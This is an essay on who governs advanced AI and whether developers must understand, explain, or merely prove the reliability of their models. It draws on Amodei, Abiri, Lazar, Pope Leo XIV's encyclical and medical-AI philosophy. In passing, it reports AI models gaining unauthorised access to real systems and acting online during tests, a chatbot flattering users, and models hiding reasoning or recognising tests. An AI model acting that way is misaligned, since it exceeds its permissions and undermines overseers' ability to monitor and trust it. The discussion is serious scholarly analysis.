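*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that private firms make many of the most consequential decisions about advanced AI, including what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Some of the people who run these firms agree that this is a problem. In November 2025, CBS News asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). Three months later, he said that power had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

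These remarks are an admission that the companies have great influence, but not that they govern. The best evidence that they govern is the rules they write. A developer decides which requests its model will refuse and enforces that decision on everyone who uses the model. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri compares this with social media, where companies wrote rules in legal language and set up appeals, and Meta created a court-like Oversight Board. Abiri thinks such procedures made moderation less arbitrary but did not show why these companies should be in charge of public speech.

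Newspaper editors, like AI companies, decide what people see, and few people think editors need permission from voters. If AI companies are different, it must be because they affect more people in more parts of life and those people have fewer alternatives. Both are matters of degree, so a small developer with many competitors may owe the public much less than a dominant one.

Defenders of private firms usually argue that firms don't need a mandate from voters. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes businesses as earning legitimacy through competition, contracts and accountability to shareholders, and consumers as validating companies by buying from them. On this view, a customer who dislikes a model's rules can leave. Lazar replies that consent counts only when people have a reasonable alternative, and that giving up digital services altogether is too great a burden to be one. Lazar also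 argues that one person's consent affects others, because the data that person shares allow a company to draw conclusions about them.

The reply about alternatives is weaker for AI models than for social networks, because people who change chatbots can usually carry on with the same work, while people who leave a social network lose touch with those who stay. But the freedom to leave protects only customers. Northpointe's customers are courts, and a defendant cannot take his case to a court with better software. Customers also have to know about a rule before they can leave because of it, so even the defence based on competition requires companies to disclose their rules.

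The freedom to leave also does not help people who never use AI but might be harmed by a dangerous model. However, a company probably does not govern people by putting them at risk. A chemical plant endangers its neighbours without governing them, and they have a claim to know about the danger simply because it threatens them. Lazar's argument therefore applies more clearly to the rules companies impose through their models than to their decisions about when to release a model.

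So far AI companies have largely chosen their own constraints. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) acknowledges that the leading companies have invested more in safety than any law required. But they write their own commitments, define the risks and select the tests. In May 2025 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises as its models become more capable. Outside observers thought the revision weakened several commitments, but no outside body could demand a justification or impose consequences.

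### The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) reaches some of the same conclusions from Catholic social teaching. It is his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, and concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended its presentation at the Vatican on 25 May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

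The pope observes early in the letter that states used to direct most innovation, but that private companies with more resources than many governments now do. When a few companies control platforms, data and computing power, he adds, their power tends to become opaque and escape public oversight. In paragraph 98 he writes that everyone, including the designers of AI systems, has only a limited understanding of how the systems work. Developers "cultivate" a system more than they build it, creating a framework within which it grows, and its internal representations and computations remain unknown. He concludes that people need both more scientific research and more moral reflection.

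In paragraph 105, Pope Leo XIV connects this ignorance with responsibility. He wants responsibility clearly defined at every stage, from those who design a system to those who rely on it for decisions, and says that opaque internal processes make it harder to assign responsibility and correct errors. He defines accountability as being able to identify who must answer for a decision, justify it, monitor it and, when necessary, contest it and repair the damage. These tasks usually belong to different parties, because a company can justify its own decision but someone else has to challenge it. In the next paragraph he looks beyond the company, calling for robust laws, independent oversight, informed users and a political system that does its job. He also defends slower adoption as, at times, a form of care.

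The letter's most political claim is in paragraph 107, where Pope Leo XIV writes that "a more moral AI is not enough" if a few people determine its morality. He is responding to developers who speak of "alignment", the effort to make AI act in accordance with human values. He says other people must be able to debate the ethical framework openly and judge it by shared standards of justice. Otherwise, he warns, the few who control AI will build their own morality into it as an "invisible infrastructure". He adds that communities should be able to make choices and corrections themselves, rather than only oversee standards that others have already set.

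Religion News Service (2026) read this passage as a reference to companies such as Anthropic, though it names none. Anthropic had published a 79-page "constitution" in January 2026 describing the values it wants its Claude models to have. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), Abiri praises the document's seriousness but objects, much as the pope does, that Anthropic alone decided its contents and that publishing it did not make the company answerable to the people it affects.

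Abiri also points to a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for a model. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own at the time. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri notes with some frustration that the 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment. The experiment shows that the public can contribute without making a model worse. But principles can differ without conflicting, so the partial overlap doesn't show that the public rejects the company's values. A thousand Americans also cannot authorise anything on behalf of users in other countries.

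The encyclical ends its discussion of governance with an appeal to developers, in paragraph 111. Pope Leo XIV tells them that innovation can be a way to take part in God's work of creation, and that they therefore bear a particular ethical and spiritual responsibility. He says that every design choice reflects a vision of humanity, and that a developer, like an author or an artist, should consider the values their work conveys. He asks developers to build values in transparently, with responsibility towards the communities affected, and to take care that what they cultivate is good.

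Only a believer can accept the claims about creation and about the grace on which the pope thinks human fulfilment depends. But a secular reader can agree that design choices carry values, since any system that scores people must measure some things and ignore others. A secular reader can also accept the central claims of paragraphs 105 to 107, that it is hard to hold someone responsible for an unexplained result and that rules written by those who control a technology may serve their own interests. By Rawls's standard, citizens of any faith could offer one another these reasons when arguing for a law.

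Human dignity is harder to classify. Pope Leo XIV bases it on the belief that God made people in his image, but he also quotes Pope Francis's view that reason can establish it, and he praises the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a shared language for it. A secular reader who believes in equal dignity on other grounds can still follow most of the argument.

The pope holds that some moral truths are universal, so he cannot object to a few people determining an AI's morality on the ground that no moral view is better than another. If a company got morality right, he would need another reason to object. Lazar's reason is that being right does not give anyone the right to rule. The pope comes close to this when he rejects the assumption that technical power confers a right to govern. He leads a church whose members did not elect him, so he could hardly add that all authority comes from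 voters, but he does ask for regular assessments of how the church's ministers use their authority.

### What the public would have to be told

To judge whether a company is using this kind of power properly, citizens would need to know what its system is for, which values and rules the developers trained into it, and what data they used. They would also need to know which failures the company has found, who made the main choices, and on whose authority. Nearly all of this information is in contracts, policies, test results and the memories of staff, rather than in the model's internal computation.

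Australia's automated search for welfare overpayments shows how much such information can reveal. Lazar reports that a class action revealed that the system had produced mistaken debts by averaging people's incomes, which it should not have done. He also discusses online copyright, which governments leave platforms to enforce. The platforms remove too much because they fear liability, and this in effect rewrites the law. Lazar wants an audit trail that shows who made such a choice and who authorised them to make it, tracing that authority back to the public. People could discover that this trail is broken without examining the filtering software.

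Chatbots raise the same questions. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a long description of the model's risks but withheld its training data and number of parameters. Citizens could use the training data to judge whether the company was entitled to it and whether it suited the purpose, but knowing the number of parameters would barely help them judge legitimacy. Lazar adds that GPT-4's refusals could come from its original training, later adjustment or a separate filter, and that they matched OpenAI's vague terms of service only loosely.

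Published values can also leave out the cases that matter most. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models, and it told *TIME* that models for the American military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri concludes that the constitution does not govern the military models, which is slightly stronger than what the company said. Either way, someone outside the company should know which rules apply to those models, and by Lazar's argument that could be a legislative committee meeting in private.

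When a company cannot explain individual outputs, Abiri suggests that it instead publish stable principles stating what the system is meant to do and not do, send short, plain-language letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and let people ask for a review. But Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief that power is rightful, and a company might win that belief without deserving it. These substitutes satisfy Lazar's requirement only if the published principles accurately describe how the system behaves.

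Documents alone may not be enough to check whether the explanations given by those who hold power are true. Lazar concludes that technical explanations of how models work are not essential, but two of his demands come close to requiring them. He wants to know whether a trivial change in the input would have altered a decision, which outsiders can test by running the model again. He also wants to know whether the model relied on features that matter or on mere correlations, and tests of its behaviour may not show which.

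He also compares a community that relies on models nobody understands to a man who makes every decision by his horoscope and happens to prosper. The man is less in charge of his life than someone who makes the same choices and knows why they are right. The comparison supports a stronger duty than the one Lazar settles on, because the man still would not know why the advice was good even if he knew who wrote his horoscope, had freely chosen the astrologer and could dismiss her at any time.

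## The view that developers must understand what they release

Disclosure does little good when a model is too complex for its own engineers to understand. Some people therefore argue that developers have a prior duty to learn how their own systems work. They would have this duty even if nobody asked for an explanation, because its purpose is to prevent harm.

### The argument from care

The argument has three premises.

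1. Anyone who makes something that could do grave harm must take reasonable steps to foresee that harm.
2. Trained AI models can behave in ways that testing did not reveal.
3. Studying a model's internal workings is a reasonable step towards foreseeing such behaviour.

On this view, a developer who releases a potentially dangerous model without studying its internals does wrong, even if the model never harms anyone. The philosopher W. K. Clifford defended a similar conclusion in 1877. He imagined a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them to save the cost of an overhaul, and sends the ship to sea full of emigrants. Clifford held that the owner would be just as guilty if the ship arrived safely. Courts usually award damages for negligence only when somebody suffers harm, but that rule concerns compensation and does not make the shipowner's conduct acceptable.

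Few people dispute the first premise, which already applies to makers of cars and boilers. The second also has good evidence behind it. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, made it flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI had tested the update, but Goodfire points out in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that the problem became apparent only when users reported it. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has an interest in the example. The example supports Goodfire's case less than it seems to, because OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not tested specifically for flattery before release. A better test might have caught the problem without anyone looking inside the model.

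More serious incidents came to light in the summer of 2026. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times during cybersecurity evaluations, and Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm while pursuing a narrow task. Testing had already revealed both tendencies, and the company had described them in earlier reports, but knowing about them was not enough to prevent the incidents. Anthropic concluded that lasting progress also depends on understanding how such tendencies arise.

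The argument depends mostly on the third premise, because a precaution is reasonable only if its benefit justifies its burden. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known version of this test in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss, then omitting the precaution is negligent when B < P × L. Studying a model's internals would reduce the risk without removing it, so P here should be the reduction in probability beyond what testing already achieves.

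When the possible loss is a catastrophe, even a tiny reduction in its probability would justify heavy spending. But the same calculation would justify almost any precaution, and no company can take them all. The third premise therefore needs evidence that looking inside a model reveals dangers a company would miss if it spent the same money on more testing, monitoring or security.

The best argument for this view concerns deception. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei writes that testing a model for deceit by talking to it is like asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. He also describes an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some of them using interpretability tools, which shows that the tools can be useful but not that the teams needed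 them.

Later evidence makes the premise more plausible. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so this check may now miss more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation of its analysis that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The premise is therefore strongest for models that could hide what they are doing, and much weaker for a loan-scoring model, because a bank can compare its predictions with whether borrowers repaid.

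### Amodei's essay and his later proposals

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei writes that developers grow AI models more than they build them, as Pope Leo XIV also did a year later. An ordinary program does something because a programmer wrote code for it, but when a generative model summarises a financial document, its developers have no precise idea why it produces one word rather than another.

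He thinks many of the risks people associate with AI follow from this ignorance. Developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour that they cannot predict. They can find "jailbreaks", tricks that get round a model's safeguards, only by trial and error. They cannot settle whether models tend to seek power, so the debate rests on theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable.

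His strongest statement is about systems that he thought might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027 and would together amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Because they would be central to the economy and national security and would act with great autonomy, he considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". This is more cautious than it sounds. Researchers already knew a little about how models work, so humanity was not totally ignorant, and a statement about humanity does not assign a duty to any particular company. He comes closer to asserting a moral claim at the end of the essay, where he writes that "we deserve to understand our own creations" before they transform our lives.

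Amodei hopes for the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI models, with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including a tendency to lie. In 2025 he was willing to bet strongly that this would exist within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. On these timelines, powerful systems could easily arrive first, which is why he describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence.

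He asks other companies, naming Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to spend more on interpretability, and encourages academics, especially neuroscientists, to join in. He wants governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposes making the scans compulsory, because the methods were too immature for a law to specify. He also wants controls on chip exports to China, which might give democracies a lead of a year or two. They could use part of that time to get interpretability to work. In a footnote he compares resisting the market to stopping a freight train with a toe, and he does not ask any company to hold back a model it does not understand.

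In January 2026 Amodei still thought transparency laws were the right place to start. Transformer, in *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, called this gradual approach "dangerously naive" for someone who expected powerful AI within a year or two. By June he agreed that transparency was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, for loss of control, and for automated research that could make these dangers worse. He also proposed that governments be able to block a model that fails, as they can ground an unsafe aircraft.

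In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for companies to slow down. AI was already helping to build its successors, and he feared that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He thought an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He had thus come to see restraint, as well as research, as part of a developer's responsibility.

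### Whether it is an excuse that models are grown

Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, made a similar point about ignorance at the Vatican in May 2026. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he says that people understand an aeroplane because they designed every part and know the physics that acts on it, but that AI models are "grown", on a structure loosely modelled on the brain and from an enormous body of human writing. He says his team keeps finding things inside them that he calls mysterious and even unsettling, such as internal states that function like joy or fear.

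Developers grow their models, which explains why they don't understand them but does not reduce their duty of care. Nobody blames a gardener for the exact shape of a branch, but English and American law hold the keeper of a tiger liable for the injuries it causes, even though no one designed the tiger. People who choose to keep something dangerous and unpredictable have more reason to be careful than people who keep something they understand.

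Olah also said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing right. Companies must make money and stay at the forefront of research, governments compete with one another, and people are proud and ambitious. He believes that many of his colleagues sincerely want to do right but are still influenced by these pressures, so the companies need informed critics who are not subject to them. This bears on the third premise of the argument from care, because a company that decides for itself how much study is reasonable also stands to lose from any delay, and so has a motive to decide that it has done enough.

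### Duties that developers already have

The argument from care derives a new duty from the familiar duty to avoid harm. In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) also start from existing duties, which they consider a better foundation than a universal right to explanation. They borrow the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's idea that a moral duty has authority only if the people involved could change places and still accept it. For example, a small-business owner can demand that a bank employee judge her loan application on its merits, provided she accepts that she would owe him the same if he were the applicant. Both must also be able to give reasons and respond to them.

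Brand and Nannini argue that an AI system cannot take part in such a relationship, because it can never be in the applicant's position. The duty therefore stays with the employee. If he approves whatever an opaque model recommends, the only reason he can give is that the AI said so, and he becomes an instrument of the model. Like Cheon's doctor, he needs an explanation to judge the recommendation for himself, and here he already owed the applicant that judgement.

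Their contrast between duties and rights is less sharp than they suggest, since they accept that a claim right and its matching duty are the same relation seen from two sides. They also conclude too quickly that the employee has no other reason to give, because he might point to the model's record of accuracy. Their argument applies to developers only indirectly. The employee owes the applicant a reasoned judgement, so the bank must give him the means to make one, and the bank depends on the developer for those means. This works for software that advises a person, but less well for an AI agent that carries out a long task alone, because nobody is there to endorse each step. The argument from care is a better basis for the duty in the case of the systems that worry Amodei most.

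Professional codes also impose duties on the people who build AI. The Association for Computing Machinery, an international society of computing professionals, revised its code of ethics in 2018. The code requires members to evaluate systems thoroughly, take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning, and tell the appropriate parties about a system's limitations. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members must reassess them frequently while the system is in use or not deploy it. The IEEE, a society of engineers, requires its members to put public safety first and disclose dangers promptly.

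Neither code requires anyone to understand a model's internal workings. The ACM's code even allows members to deploy a system whose behavior they cannot predict, as long as they reassess it frequently. The codes also apply to individual members rather than companies, and the societies can do little more than expel a member who breaks them.

### "Ought implies can"

Taylor's doubts that explanations can be extracted threatened the right to an explanation, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If nobody can understand a large AI model, the same principle, usually associated with Kant, seems to free developers from any duty to understand their models.

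A developer could have a duty either to understand a model or not to release it. This is consistent with "ought implies can", because a developer who cannot understand a model can still choose not to release it. Similarly, a person with very poor eyesight has no duty to see the road clearly but still has a duty not to drive, which they can always fulfil.

A company can hold a model back even if its rivals would then overtake it, so it would be wrong to reply that it has no choice. Its losses may be great enough to outweigh a pro tanto duty, but the company has to show that they are, and to count other people's losses as well as its own. Even when a developer cannot meet a duty now, that does not always excuse it. Someone who gambles away borrowed money cannot repay it on the agreed day, but the lender can still rightly complain. A developer that spent years making models more powerful while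 doing almost nothing to study them would be in a similar position.

These points separate three duties that would require different things of a company today. The most demanding is a duty to achieve understanding. In 2025 Amodei reported that researchers had found about 30 million features, or recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Since nobody can yet explain a whole model, nobody can have a duty to do so now. The leading research groups have moved towards narrower aims. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 18 months, and Smith writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. A company could more reasonably have a duty to achieve something limited, such as finding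 out, before it releases a more powerful model, why its existing one attacked a real computer system.

A duty to try would require a company to give researchers enough money, computing power and time with each model before release. Amodei adds that developers should be very hesitant to train a model on the results of interpretability tests, because the tests would then stop being an independent check. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a goal of roughly this kind, which it has since moved to its archive of *Previous goals* (2026). It planned to use interpretability to assess its models and learn things that behavioural tests alone would miss. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding, and warned that the work might not be finished by the time a new model was first released.

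Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October 2026. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that every recent system card, the report it publishes with a new model, included interpretability evidence. It also admitted that it had tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models less than it had intended. Its current *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) has no replacement alignment goal because the company is still considering which goals would be most effective.

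Anthropic could have met its goal and still released a model before its researchers had finished studying the model's internal workings. This is the main weakness of a duty only to try to understand a model. Outsiders also struggle to tell a serious effort from a token one. A large research team is weak evidence, since a rich company can afford one and ignore it. Delaying a profitable release because the researchers were not ready would be better evidence.

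Read strictly, a duty not to release what the developer does not understand would force every leading company to withdraw its models, including from people who use them safely. By the same standard, doctors would have to stop prescribing some effective drugs. A more plausible version would apply only when a model could cause grave harm and neither testing nor other safeguards could make that harm sufficiently unlikely. Even this version goes further than Amodei's proposals of June 2026, under which the government could block a model if independent testing pointed to unacceptable risks. The duty would require the developer to withhold the model until it had adequate grounds for thinking it safe. In November he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely, but a company can believe that without understanding its latest model.

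The word "release" may also be too narrow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* treats some kinds of misalignment as more likely to cause catastrophic harm when its models are used inside the company, where they help to build their successors, than when customers use them. Anthropic's rules allow temporary internal deployment of a model before its audit is finished. If the duty is meant to prevent harm, it should cover any use in which a model could do serious damage.

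Amodei's main objection to a one-sided halt is that it would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. That could be a good reason to override the duty, but any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use it. A company that relies on it would need to show that holding back the particular model until the research is done would make the world more dangerous.

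### Whether the companies that profit can be believed

Anthropic gains from appearing responsible, and Amodei is open about this. He wrote in 2025 that the company would use interpretability to seek a "unique advantage", especially in industries where customers pay for explanations. Lenders, for example, cannot legally use an opaque model for some mortgage decisions. In November 2026 he added that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice when they heard this. The Next Web reported in *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered* that the company was in talks to raise $30 billion at a $900 billion valuation when Olah spoke at the Vatican. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called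 on the industry to slow down. Karpf objects to entrusting Amodei with so much power, even if his concern is genuine.

These facts do not refute the argument from care, because none of its three premises depends on Amodei's sincerity. Similarly, a lock manufacturer profits when people worry about burglars, but burglars are real and anyone can check whether the locks work. Amodei would add that the profit is useful, since companies that compete to look responsible may end up behaving responsibly.

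The objection is stronger against a company's account of what the duty requires. A company that leads in interpretability has an interest in a duty to study models, which it already fulfils better than its rivals, and in laws that require only disclosure. Amodei's 2025 proposals fitted this interest closely. His 2026 proposals fit it less well because compulsory testing and limits on speed would constrain Anthropic too, although a leading company may lose less than its rivals if everyone slows down.

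The objection is strongest when the public has to rely on a company's word about how well it understands its models. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission that, although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Outside review has been similarly limited. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the company's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The company has since begun working with outside evaluators based inside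 it. They are meant to have access like that of employees, so they could see what its reports leave out.

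## The view that reliability is owed and explanation is not

On one view, developers owe people good evidence that a system is reliable, but not an explanation of how it works. Doctors already treat patients on that basis. Electroconvulsive therapy is highly effective against severe depression although nobody knows how it works, and doctors used penicillin for decades before anyone understood its action. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard give both examples in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*, where they set out the case for this view in order to answer it. If patients may accept such treatments, it seems they may also rely on an opaque program that has done equally well in tests.

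### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made this case in 2019. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts understand the forces on a bridge well enough to explain every choice in its design. Medical theories are much less dependable than the trials that test them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed that this was false. Their explanation did harm because it was plausible enough for people to trust an operation that nobody had tested properly.

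If a hospital picks a readable program that misses more cancers than an opaque one, some patients die as a result. London concludes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that patients gain something to offset the risk.

London wants hospitals to use a program only for the exact task on which someone has confirmed its accuracy. He also wants developers to test it on data from several settings, compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it afterwards. One of his examples is a model that predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was correct, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have discharged some of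 the patients in most danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and adjust. London replies that the opaque model had accurately predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for something else. But someone has to notice what a model is actually predicting, and reading the model is one way to do that before anyone is hurt.

The argument is harder to extend beyond medicine. A patient and her doctor both want her to recover, so a program that is reliable for one is usually reliable for the other. A bank, however, wants to avoid bad debts, and its model may do that well while refusing many people who would have repaid. Patients also don't have to follow the criteria a scanner applies, whereas Washington's teachers needed to know what the school system expected of them.

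### Believing a result without an explanation

Durán and Jongsma's *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) defends a theory of knowledge called computational reliabilism, which fits London's advice. It holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor could then justifiably trust a program's recommended dose of chemotherapy without knowing how the program calculated it, much as she trusts a thermometer.

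Reliability here requires more than a high test score. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might score well and still not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality. This condition is sensible, but checking whether a system meets it can require some explanation. Anyone can see that this program uses faces, but when a model takes thousands of inputs, an expert may be unable to judge whether it relies on the right ones without some insight into how it works.

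Durán and Jongsma also argue that attempts at transparency only move the problem from one program to another. Suppose researchers use a second program to show which features of a mole led the first program to diagnose skin cancer. The second program may produce a persuasive coloured map, but the researchers need a reason to believe that the map shows what the first program did, and they cannot survey the second program either. This argument does not apply to interpretable models, which need no second program. It is also weaker than it seems against post-hoc explanation, because by Durán and Jongsma's own theory, researchers could justifiably believe the second program if it had a good record, for instance if it correctly predicted how the diagnosis would change when someone altered the picture.

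Defenders of this view do not claim that a reliable result settles what a doctor should do. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who is justified in believing that a patient has cancer but not yet justified in giving chemotherapy. The paper adds that the question of what to believe is hard to separate in practice from the question of what to do. A program that recommends chemotherapy may already contain a judgement about how much pain is worth how much extra life, and neither the doctor nor the patient can find that judgement and disagree with it.

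A reliable system can also become unreliable. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that has learned, correctly, that people in one postcode tend to have more serious cancers because of a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the program may start to overestimate the danger, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have done any harm. The patients survive, so the operations appear to have worked. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would reveal the mistake. They point out that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. London's demand for continued checking is the right response, but it makes reliability a burdensome duty.

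### Finding discrimination, and deciding what needs explaining

Many people want explanations because they fear that an opaque model discriminates. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that they can check for discrimination without an explanation. She questions whether there is an important "black box problem", partly because "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. As Buijsman summarises her argument, anyone with access to the pattern of outcomes can identify a bias, and engineers have techniques for reducing it without understanding the model. New York's regulator took this approach to the Apple Card when it compared credit decisions for similar men and women.

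Sometimes testing outcomes is better than asking for reasons. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, describes a program that recognised cancerous moles better than dermatologists did but performed poorly on dark skin. A separate test on dark-skinned patients would have exposed the fault, but a list of the program's reasons would not have, because the program did not count skin colour for or against anyone.

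Outcome tests also have limits. They need many cases and a record of which group each person belongs to, and a small employer may have neither. The result can also depend on which applicants the tester counts as similar. Above all, these tests can show that a bank refuses women more often than comparable men, but not whether a particular woman was refused a loan because of her sex. Krishnan's argument therefore works much better for a regulator than for an individual with a complaint.

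Robbins's main objection is that principles of explicability apply the requirement to the system making a decision, when it should apply to the decision itself. When his daughter hits her brother, he asks her to explain herself, but when she suddenly starts dancing and says she doesn't know why, he lets it go. The hitting calls for an explanation because it hurts someone, and nobody would conclude from this that children in general must be explicable. Similarly, refusing a loan calls for an explanation whether a person or a machine refuses it, but flagging a card payment as possible fraud does not, because the customer can confirm the payment.

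Robbins's most striking example is a program that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93 per cent accurate, against 73 per cent for human operators, and on average 30 seconds faster. A rule that all AI must be explicable would ban it. Robbins says the program cannot cause harm, because if it misses a case the caller is no worse off than without it. In a footnote, however, he mentions the worry that operators may come to assume there is no heart attack unless the program detects one. If that happened, the program could lead to deaths, and only a study of operators using it would show whether it did.

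Robbins is stricter than the other sceptics about decisions that do need explaining. He thinks nobody should use machine learning for them, and any automation should follow rules that people have written. He argues that an explanation helps only if a person can check whether the model relied on acceptable considerations. But a person who already knows which considerations are acceptable could write them into an ordinary program, and would not need machine learning.

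The catch is weaker than it looks. A loan officer may know that income and debts should count and height should not, without knowing how much weight to give each debt. Machine learning can estimate the weights from past loans, and the officer could still use an explanation to check whether the model had used height. Robbins is right, however, that the stakes of a decision determine whether it needs explaining. A duty that applied only to AI, whatever the stakes, would cover moves in a board game but not a clerk's unexplained refusal.

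### Whether machines face a double standard

People are opaque too. Zerilli and colleagues, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, observe that people are often mistaken about their real motives and hide this by inventing reasons afterwards. A loan officer may sincerely tell an applicant that her debts were too high when he was really put off by her accent. Zerilli and colleagues worry that critics hold machines to a standard of transparency that no person could meet. Taylor reports that Günther and Kasirzadeh, by contrast, would hold automated systems to a higher standard than people.

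One reason for a higher standard is that a faulty model can make the same mistake about every applicant in the country, whereas a prejudiced officer harms only the people who come to his desk. Another, as Rubel and colleagues noted, is that people know less about how software fails than about how other people fail. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway.

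These are good reasons to test a model more thoroughly than an employee before using it. But they don't clearly refute the symmetry thesis, since a borrower has the same things at stake whether a machine or a loan officer refuses her.

The comparison between a model and a brain is also slightly unfair to people. Institutions rarely rely on what their officials say about their own psychology. A judge gives written reasons, and a higher court can check them against the law and the evidence, whatever the judge's private motives were. Buijsman similarly argues that even an imperfect human explanation gives other people something to assess. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct, and that this serves the goals of transparency better than transparency itself does. People could then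 demand the same kind of justification from a machine as from an official.

But a correct decision can have a disgraceful cause. Robbins imagines an algorithm that flags someone as a dangerous criminal because of their race, when the person happens to be dangerous. A justification based on the person's record would be true but would hide the discrimination. Evidence that decisions are correct therefore has to be combined with tests for discrimination like those Krishnan recommends.

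### Objections to the right itself

Taylor's doubts about a right to explanation go beyond the technical difficulty of extracting explanations. She imagines a mortgage applicant who learns that the bank refused her because she lacked a long loan history. That may be enough if she only wants to apply again. If she wants to know whether the bank is fair, she has to ask why loan history counts, since it might be a sign of responsible borrowing or only of being well off. That question asks for a reason, and Taylor holds that an algorithm has no reasons to give.

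The applicant can ask the bank instead. Taylor accepts that an algorithm may reflect the reasons of the company using it, but replies that companies usually hide those reasons too. But a company can choose to disclose its reasons, so its secrecy does not show that a right to explanation demands the impossible. Vredenburgh's right was in any case a claim against institutions. The case is harder when nobody at the bank decided that loan history should count, because the model learned to use it from the data. An honest bank would then say that loan history predicts repayment and that it has no other reason for using it. This is a poor explanation, but the applicant can use it to argue that prediction alone is not a good enough reason to refuse her.

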